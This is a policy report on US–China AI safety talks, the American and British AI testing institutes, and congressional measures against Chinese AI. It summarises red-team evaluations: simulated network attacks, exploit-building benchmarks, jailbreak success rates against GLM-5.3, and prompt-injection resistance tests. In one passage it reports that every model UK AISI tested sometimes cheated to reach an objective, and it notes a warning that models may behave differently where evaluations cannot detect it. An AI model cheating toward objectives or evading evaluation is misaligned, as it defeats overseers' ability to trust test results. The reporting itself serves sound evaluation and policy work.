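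### Who speaks for the president

Bessent leads the talks because Trump asked him to. In his November speech, Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Treasury has no AI testers, but it has other reasons to be involved. Bessent already handled trade with He Lifeng, and after Mythos appeared, his department worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software.

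Moving the talks from diplomats to economic officials may help on the Chinese side. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, outranks ordinary ministers, so he has a better chance than the Foreign Ministry of getting experts from the regulators and security ministries to attend, although the security ministries may answer to other leaders.

Trump listens to Bessent, but Bessent cannot give orders to the Commerce Department, whose testers and licensing officials he would need most. When reporters asked in May about approvals for Nvidia's H200 chips, Bessent said that he knew nothing about them and that Commerce made such decisions. By November he had aired differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. He then played them down, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". That may well be true, but it means Trump would have to settle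 any disagreement about what to share with China. Until he did, Bessent could promise an exchange of test methods that Lutnick's staff were not ready to carry out.

The intelligence agencies now have a larger role as well. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton oversees agencies that spy on Chinese AI and protect American secrets, which gives them reason to oppose sharing test results. But his position could also speed up approval, because if he and Bessent agreed on what American testers could tell their Chinese counterparts, few officials outside the group could easily overrule them. It is unclear how involved the Force will be in the China talks.

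In September the NSA joined in publicly accusing Chinese companies of theft, and twelve days later Bessent offered China an alert system. The two moves may reflect a lack of coordination between agencies, or the president's habit of applying pressure before he bargains. Either way, a Chinese official would have had trouble telling which move represented American policy.

The agencies quickly adopted Trump's preferred wording. He had complained on social media about the word "artificial" before he proposed "super intelligence" to the UN General Assembly in September. The State Department instructed its staff almost at once, Российская газета reports, and the testing centre changed its name that autumn. Officials could make this change without harming their agencies. An order to share test methods with China would probably meet more resistance, because it would require officials to accept a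 security risk and answer for it later.

### What a president can start

Trump could easily begin working with China on AI because he needed no vote in Congress and no new money. The White House announced an incident channel five days after Bessent's proposal in New York. But Trump had the same powers throughout 2025 and held no AI talks with China, so the law cannot explain why he acted when he did.

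The events of 2026 partly explain Trump's change of course. Mythos and the attacks by OpenAI's agents would have put pressure on any president. In September American politicians and technology executives were calling for tighter rules, and Anthropic's Amodei published a widely read essay in favour of slowing development to improve safety. Yet Biden had held talks in 2024 without any such emergency. Trump himself decided to change policy, though events probably influenced when he did so.

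The two governments have moved much faster on trade than on AI. Trump and Xi also created a Board of Trade to negotiate lower tariffs, and it began operating in the week of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Its task covered $30 billion of goods in each direction, and it had a working group on farm trade. Six months after the Beijing visit, the AI dialogue had a name and a lead American official, but its incident channel had no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

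Some of the delay is due to the subject being new. Trade officials have negotiated tariffs for generations, but nobody has run an AI incident channel between rivals before. The president's authority over testing is also limited. He can order the testing centre to explain its methods to Chinese officials, and he can have material declassified. He would still need the companies' cooperation and a Chinese partner with permission to reply, neither of which he can simply order. There is some interest in China. The newsletter aisafetychina, which covers AI safety in China, quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

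### What a successor can end

The 2026 arrangements would be as easy to abandon as Geneva was. They consist of statements and fact sheets, which a new president could let lapse without an announcement. They also depend more than Geneva did on two people, Trump and Xi. In his November speech, Bessent said that their relationship now defines relations between the two countries and called the number of their meetings historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor might not want to meet Xi four times a year. Trump himself might stop wanting to if the trade truce broke down.

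Some US–China channels have outlasted the presidents who opened them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that AI officials learn from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Talks on comparing test methods could meet those conditions more easily than a dialogue on all the risks and benefits of AI.

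The maritime talks also show that Beijing can stop a channel as easily as Washington can. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Even when a channel exists, officials may not answer it. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. For this reason, an assessment published in China-US Focus after Geneva questioned the value of an AI incident hotline. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides to recognise shared weaknesses but not to trust each other first. He also said that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help them establish the facts early in a crisis.

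By the four tests, presidential policy is a temporary constraint, and any cooperation that rests on it alone is also temporary, because one person can reverse either. The refusal to talk lasted less than two years, and the Geneva channel did not last beyond the administration that opened it. Interest in talking seems more durable than any particular channel. A Democratic and a Republican president have each opened AI talks with Xi, and the danger that AI will help people attack computer networks will not end with Trump's term. The next president will probably have reasons to talk to Beijing about AI, but may have to start again with new people. Starting again is less likely to be necessary if officials who stay on between administrations, such as the testers at NIST, have already met their Chinese counterparts and have a date for the next meeting.

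## The American and British testing institutes: from safety to security and standards

The testing centre at NIST stayed open after Trump returned to office, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it new instructions. Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier. Both governments told their testers to focus more on threats to national security, and the United States also asked its testers to help the country compete with China.

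### What Britain added and dropped

A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, narrowed this remit and announced on 14 February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name suited its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and removed bias and freedom of speech, which he said other programmes in his department were dealing with.

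Kyle's two main reasons were that the public expected such an institute to deal with security and that Britain could not enjoy AI's economic benefits unless it reduced the risks. Fortune (2025) noted that this closely matched the mood of the Paris summit that week, where Vance had attacked excessive caution. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics thought the change went deeper than that. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, although Kyle insisted that the testing institute's work "won't change". The critics were right about bias, but Kyle has the better case on the behaviour of the models themselves. His letter kept loss of control on the agenda,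 and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes research the testing institute published in July 2026, in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach an objective.

After the change, the institute still covered all the dangers that China's own safety framework emphasises. Kyle told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and named no adversary. But he also described its close work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute would presumably need their consent before sharing anything they had helped to produce.

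### The American centre's new instructions

The US AI Safety Institute was set up to advance the science and practice of AI safety, and it put much of its effort into working with foreign partners. According to NIST, the institute and Britain jointly tested a model before its release, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not a founding member of the network. The network and NIST's consortium of outside AI experts have since dropped "safety" from their names, according to The National (2026).

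Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burkhardt told NIST's advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would shift its focus towards the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

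Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. FedScoop described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission had survived because both parties supported it. Carvao (2025) argued that the government had replaced long-term risk reduction and public accountability with innovation, speed and competitiveness. These judgments are compatible, since the staff could go on running similar tests for a different purpose. The wording seems to have been unsettled until days before the announcement, when a draft press release called the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and largely kept its old duties, including international engagement, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

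In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but little else changed. Its mandate still includes the phrases on "demonstrable risks" and "malign foreign influence" that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted from Lutnick's announcement, with "SI" replacing "AI" throughout. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties, and the table gives the likely effect of each on work with Chinese testers.

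| Duty | Effect on work with Chinese testers |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines and best practices, and help industry write voluntary standards | Permits it. Chinese testers can read and use whatever the centre publishes. |
| Make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Permits it. The wording is not limited to American companies, and China's framework covers the same dangers. |
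| Assess American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Discourages it. A Chinese partner would be helping to measure its own country's weaknesses. |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Discourages it strongly. The centre would be searching its partner's products for sabotage. |
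| Develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies | Discourages it indirectly. These agencies can object to sharing what they helped to build, and the Wolf Amendment covers OSTP. |
| Represent American interests abroad, resist burdensome foreign regulation and ensure "U.S. dominance" of standards | Permits meetings but discourages jointly written standards. |

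None of the six duties forbids contact with Chinese testers, so Bessent could bring the centre's staff to the AI dialogue without changing their mandate. But the mandate gives them no reason to go. An official proposing an exchange would have to rely mainly on the last duty and argue that explaining American test methods to Beijing helps to spread American standards. That argument fits Bessent's wish to "roll those out to the world", but it would not cover writing a method jointly with China, let alone adopting a Chinese one.

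The examples of demonstrable risks do not include loss of control, although Xi raised human control of AI in Shenzhen. The omission may matter little, because the words "such as" leave the list open. According to NIST, the centre also published advice in autumn 2026 on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. The centre could explain this advice to the officials who will run the new incident channel.

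The centre already publishes some of its methods. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, it asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Testers in China can read the draft without any agreement between the two governments, but the two sides would need to meet to discuss how they apply it.

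### Testing Chinese models without Chinese help

The centre's most visible work has come from its duty to assess adversaries' systems. CAISI reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025, and by September 2026 it had assessed five more Chinese models. In each case, the developer had published the model's weights or was about to.

According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the Beijing company's model by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers. CAISI sent no queries to Z.ai's own service, and it checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Testing the American models in the comparison probably required more cooperation from their makers, because CAISI measured their abilities with some safeguards switched off.

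CAISI and UK AISI had less freedom in testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so they must have used a copy running on someone else's servers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that they could run only a selection of tests because of this set-up, so their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, American testers would face the same difficulty with every new Chinese model and would have a reason to ask for access themselves.

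The joint test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

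The second test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. NIST cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so Kimi K3's one success there suggests a danger to small, poorly protected companies but provides little evidence about well-defended ones.

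CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without any stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI praised its resistance to hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an e-mail or document to take over an AI agent that reads it. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked, and NIST judged the model probably more resistant than other open-weight models.

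In its search for foreign influence, CAISI has developed a test that Chinese officials could hardly join, because they would have to count agreement with the Chinese Communist Party as a fault. The test gives a model a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points with which its answers agree. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

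Cooperation might have helped most with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned when it announced the model in August 2026 that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. CAISI had recently tested the previous version's safeguards and knew where they failed. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the weights were public and could no longer be recalled.

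Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that CAISI had found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so an independent test of the comparison would be useful. Their finding is at least consistent with what CAISI had seen in GLM-5.2.

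Telling Z.ai about weaknesses in its own model would reveal nothing about American models. It could reveal how CAISI tests models, but the centre had already publicly described much of its method. The political objection is harder to answer, because American companies could ask why a government laboratory was helping a Chinese competitor improve its product.

### Disputes over the results

CAISI often reports its results as the number of months by which China trails the United States, and that figure has attracted the most criticism. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

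CAISI reached its estimate with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for marking exams. It used the method to assign each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI used the American model with the score closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro's, GPT-5, which was released eight months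 earlier.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on which tasks are tested. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model scored 74 per cent on a public set of programming problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs between computer languages, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The 2025 models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3.1 was less than one percentage point behind GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge, but on a hacking benchmark it solved 40 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

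CAISI had good reasons for its choices. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. CAISI also used private questions, which developers cannot train their models on. But because the questions are private, DeepSeek cannot repeat the test to check whether CAISI ran it fairly, and the Chinese government would have no more reason to trust the score than the US government would have to trust a score from a secret Chinese test.

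The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The text of CAISI's evaluation, however, puts the American lead at roughly eight months and does not describe it as growing.

British results offer a better check because UK AISI tested some of the same models separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly. It measured only cyber abilities, while CAISI's eight-month estimate covered five fields, so the British and American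 findings need not conflict. Where the two institutes measured the same thing, they agreed closely. Both found GLM-5.2 about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, though on simulated networks UK AISI put it nearer to an older model. The institutes work closely together, but they used different tasks, so a shared political bias is unlikely to explain their agreement.

Officials have drawn broader conclusions from CAISI's results than the testers have. When CAISI reported on DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick presented the findings as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited the DeepSeek evaluation in a June 2026 letter calling for more CAISI research, which he said would strengthen America's competitive position. Asia Society warns that CAISI's link to "sometimes politicized"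 assessments of Chinese companies makes it an awkward partner for formal talks.

Beijing objects to this kind of policy in general. On 17 July 2026, the day NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment, Xi warned in Shanghai against stretching national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House interpreted this as an indirect criticism of the United States. Xi was not responding to the assessment, but Chinese officials who share his view may see a body that tests "adversary" systems as an example of what he warned against.

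### Expertise without authority in Washington

A Chinese tester trying to build a relationship with the American centre in 2026 would have had to deal with three heads in about three months. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed him out in April, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Department of War and with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. MeriTalk relays a similar account from the Washington Post. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the steps to join. The two accounts differ on the motive and on whether he had started.

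His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his existing job, a Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (*Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026).

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. If Burns did lose the post because of Anthropic, and the White House rejects other candidates from companies it dislikes, it will have fewer experts to choose from for the centre. Those it appoints may also hesitate to propose anything as controversial as a meeting with Chinese testers.

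The reported pause in publishing is similar evidence of who controls the centre's work, though its extent is unclear. Officials reportedly ordered it in June, but CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later, so either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models. All the model evaluations that NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. If that continues, the American side could offer China plenty of results on Chinese models in an exchange, but would be free to share little about its own.

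Asia Society considers the centre the largest single source of expertise in frontier model testing within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. Several stronger bodies compete with it for control of the subject. The NSA has far more influence, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates network defence, has tried to take the lead on frontier models. Many other officials also seem to have a claim on the subject. Budd sent copies of his letter to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA.

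Bessent might therefore have to win over the NSA as well as Lutnick before the centre's staff could explain their methods to Chinese testers. Trump could make this easier by putting the centre's staff in Bessent's delegation and telling one official to settle disputes over what they may share. Neither step requires new technology or a Chinese concession. The centre's lack of power to approve or block a model even helps in one way, because its staff can discuss how to test a model without seeming to negotiate over whether a company may sell it.

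Trump's officials inherited the institute from the Biden administration, reviewed it and kept it, which is good evidence that the centre will last. Its present instructions are easier to change. Lutnick re-established the centre himself, and a later commerce secretary could rewrite its duties in the same way unless Congress fixed them in law. The duty to assess Chinese models would probably survive a rewrite, since any administration would want to know what publicly downloadable models can do. A secretary who wanted an exchange with China could keep that duty, drop the reference to dominance and add international cooperation on testing.

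### Britain's room for manoeuvre

British testers formally have more freedom than American ones. Kyle did not ask them to secure British dominance, and his instruction to test models from anywhere gives them a reason to understand Chinese ones. Britain also set a diplomatic precedent by inviting China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain launched the institute and China signed the summit's declaration. The institute has already passed from a Conservative government to a Labour one, so an election threatens it less than it would a body tied to one party.

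Chatham House argues that Britain should not follow the United States if it tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban would hurt British start-ups that cannot afford American models, and because Britain's influence comes from the technical reputation of UK AISI. It favours keeping Chinese models available and concentrating on what models do. It does not propose joint work with Chinese testers, but such work would be a natural extension of its argument.

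The most capable closed models are American. UK AISI needs their developers' cooperation to test them thoroughly, and the developers can withdraw it. When Kyle announced the institute's new name, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, according to Computer Weekly. The American government can restrict this access too, as its export order on Fable and Mythos showed. British officials would have to consider the risk of losing access before sharing with Beijing anything they had learned from such a model.

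UK AISI's own figures give a rough idea of what it could lose without American cooperation. It could still test every open-weight model, but the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The institute might therefore learn about a new danger that much later, and British banks and hospitals would have that much less warning.

The American institute also depends on the British one. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with Inspect, free software from UK AISI, and the joint test of Kimi K3 used a simulated network from UK AISI's collection. Chinese testers can already download Inspect, but the network is more sensitive because a developer could train a model on its 32 steps. Britain would probably have to ask Washington before sharing the details, even though the test is British.

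Britain has the most room to cooperate with China on testing Chinese open-weight models. UK AISI and a Chinese laboratory could each download GLM-5.2, run an agreed set of public tests on it and compare their scores. Neither would have to take the other's scores on trust, because each could repeat the tests, and no American company's model would be involved. The exchange would show whether the two sides get the same results from the same tests, which they would need to know before they could interpret each other's results from more secret work. Chinese testers might still see little value in the offer, because the models they most want to examine are American and Britain cannot share them.

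## Congress: hostility to Chinese AI and the division over safety talks

Members of both parties in Congress have supported keeping Chinese AI out of parts of the government. They agree less on whether American officials should discuss AI safety with Beijing, and Congress did not vote on the 2024 or 2026 talks.

Politicians who distrust Chinese AI may object to Americans using it, to Americans sharing technology with China, or to the two governments talking about safety. Many hold only one of these objections. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, Senator Elizabeth Warren joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, at a news conference on the summit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over export controls. Also on 23 September, Warren and 16 other Democratic senators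 asked Trump to negotiate common rules with China for testing advanced AI, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. Supporting export controls is consistent with seeking common tests, because advanced chips help China build stronger models, while a common test might help China notice that one of its models is dangerous.

### Bans on using Chinese AI

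The main bans are in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer or, more broadly, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove such systems, and it bars contractors from using them in work for the department (ETO, *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*). Section 6604 bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*).

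Neither ban stops the testing centre at NIST from examining Chinese models, because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, five months after the bans became law. A Pentagon tester would need a waiver from the defence secretary to run the same model. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes that include scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its testers come under section 6604. The bans could therefore complicate joint tests of Chinese models by several American agencies. They do not restrict what American testers may tell Chinese testers about methods or results, or affect Chinese access to American models.

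The No Adversarial AI Act would extend this approach to the whole executive branch. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it in June 2025 with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat. A federal council would list AI systems from China and other adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exception, such as one for research. The testing centre would need that exception to keep downloading Chinese models. In November 2026 Moolenaar was still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, which suggests the bill had not become law.

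Another bill, which advanced in Congress in September 2026, would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill could increase demand for the kind of assessment the testing centre already publishes, which could strengthen the centre's reputation in Beijing as a tool of competition.

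Bans on the use of Chinese AI look durable. Only Congress can repeal them, and the law firm Freshfields groups them with similar measures such as section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which banned equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. That ban has stayed in force under presidents of both parties. The House passed its version of the 2026 defence act by 231 votes to 196, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), but this is weaker evidence because members were voting on the whole of American defence policy.

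### Senator Hawley's ban on joint research

One bill in Congress would restrict almost every kind of cooperation in testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it without a co-sponsor on 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had caused American technology shares to fall. He aimed to cut China off "from American ingenuity", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

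The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would bar any American person, company or university from intentionally carrying out AI research or development "in collaboration with an entity of concern". That term covers the Chinese government, the Communist Party, and every university, laboratory and company organised under Chinese law. A second clause would ban transfers of "information relating to research" on AI that take place within China, go directly to or from China or any of these bodies, or are made on their behalf. Hawley's bill defines research as systematic study aimed at fuller scientific knowledge, which would include most safety testing, and neither clause exempts safety work.

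Running a joint test would break the first clause. An American tester who explained an unpublished cyberattack exercise to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, or passed on a score, would probably break the second. A separate ban on exporting AI technology to China would rule out Chinese access to American models. The bill would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which might make it illegal to bring a Chinese model's weights into the United States to test them. Publishing a method openly might be legally safer, because the tester would not be sending it directly to a Chinese organisation or acting for one.

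An organisation that broke these rules could pay up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts, grants and licences, while an individual could pay up to $1 million. Anyone penalised for forbidden research or transfers would also lose federal financial assistance for five years. The rules would apply to private experts whom a condition on federal spending does not restrict. Brookings, for example, could hardly discuss unpublished research on testing with Tsinghua, because Tsinghua is a Chinese university.

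Officials on a diplomatic mission might have more protection. The Justice Department's 2011 opinion on the Wolf Amendment held that Congress cannot stop the president from conducting diplomacy. A later administration could make the same argument against Hawley's bill, but companies and universities could not.

Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, opposed the bill for a different reason, warning that it could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead Hawley wanted to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and the tracking site wtfvote.us showed no further action as of June 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the present session ends on 3 January 2027, Hawley will have to introduce it again.

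Congress could still enact parts of Hawley's proposal. Hawley also wanted to stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI, and the 2026 defence act includes new limits on such investment, as WilmerHale notes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the defence act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it an attractive place to attach AI measures. The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen of them. A ban on joint AI research that would fail as a separate bill could pass as one section of a defence act, and a later Congress would need the votes to remove it.

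The defence bill can also include measures that support talks. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version, which emphasises human judgement and responsibility in the military use of AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Much of that language came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee was writing rules for American forces, but it endorsed the principle that Bessent later said Trump and Xi had accepted in Shenzhen.

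### Pressure without a law

Congress can discourage contact with China without changing the law. Committees hold hearings, demand documents and publish reports, and officials and companies often change their behaviour to avoid this scrutiny. Spending committees can also threaten an agency's funding. The House Appropriations Committee voted to cut OSTP's budget after the dispute over the Wolf Amendment. Spending committees already receive quarterly notice of official travel to China by NIST staff.

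The Select Committee on China, which the House created in 2023, works mainly through such pressure. On 29 April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the Chinese developers. They also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing in person, according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). The committees later requested documents and briefings from DoorDash, the delivery company.

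The inquiry was about commercial use, but it could also make companies wary of safety contacts. If an American company found a way past a Chinese model's safeguards and told the developer how to fix them, a committee could ask for the messages, and the company would have to explain why it had helped a competitor that the chairmen consider a threat. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to keep such a finding to itself, even though disclosure would be legal and would make the model safer for its American users.

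Moolenaar and Garbarino published their results on 20 November, within hours of Trump's return from Shenzhen. In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee warn that Chinese models could follow the path of Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove because a company can download it, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name. The final customer may never learn where it came from.

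The committees found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt, and nearly as capable as the best American systems, and because no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. The committees also concluded that much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation, and that Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them.

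The evidence for these findings is uneven. Documents from three companies show why those companies chose Chinese models but not how many others did the same, and the committees themselves say that much of the use is hard to track. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This supports the claim that Chinese models are popular. On cyber risk, the committees could rely on the American testing centre's finding about Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which outsiders can check by testing the model. The committees put some of their other material in a classified annex that the public cannot check.

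The committees write in their joint report that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American testers would lose the free access they now have. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This gives the United States a reason to develop better tests and to keep them secret, since testers looking for a hidden flaw would not want those suspected of hiding it to know where they planned to look.

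The joint report makes 12 recommendations in five groups. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support an American open-weight programme. The heading on international work is about allies, and no heading is about talks with Beijing. If the administration followed this advice, the testing centre would spend more time on Chinese models but would have no new reason to exchange findings with Chinese testers.

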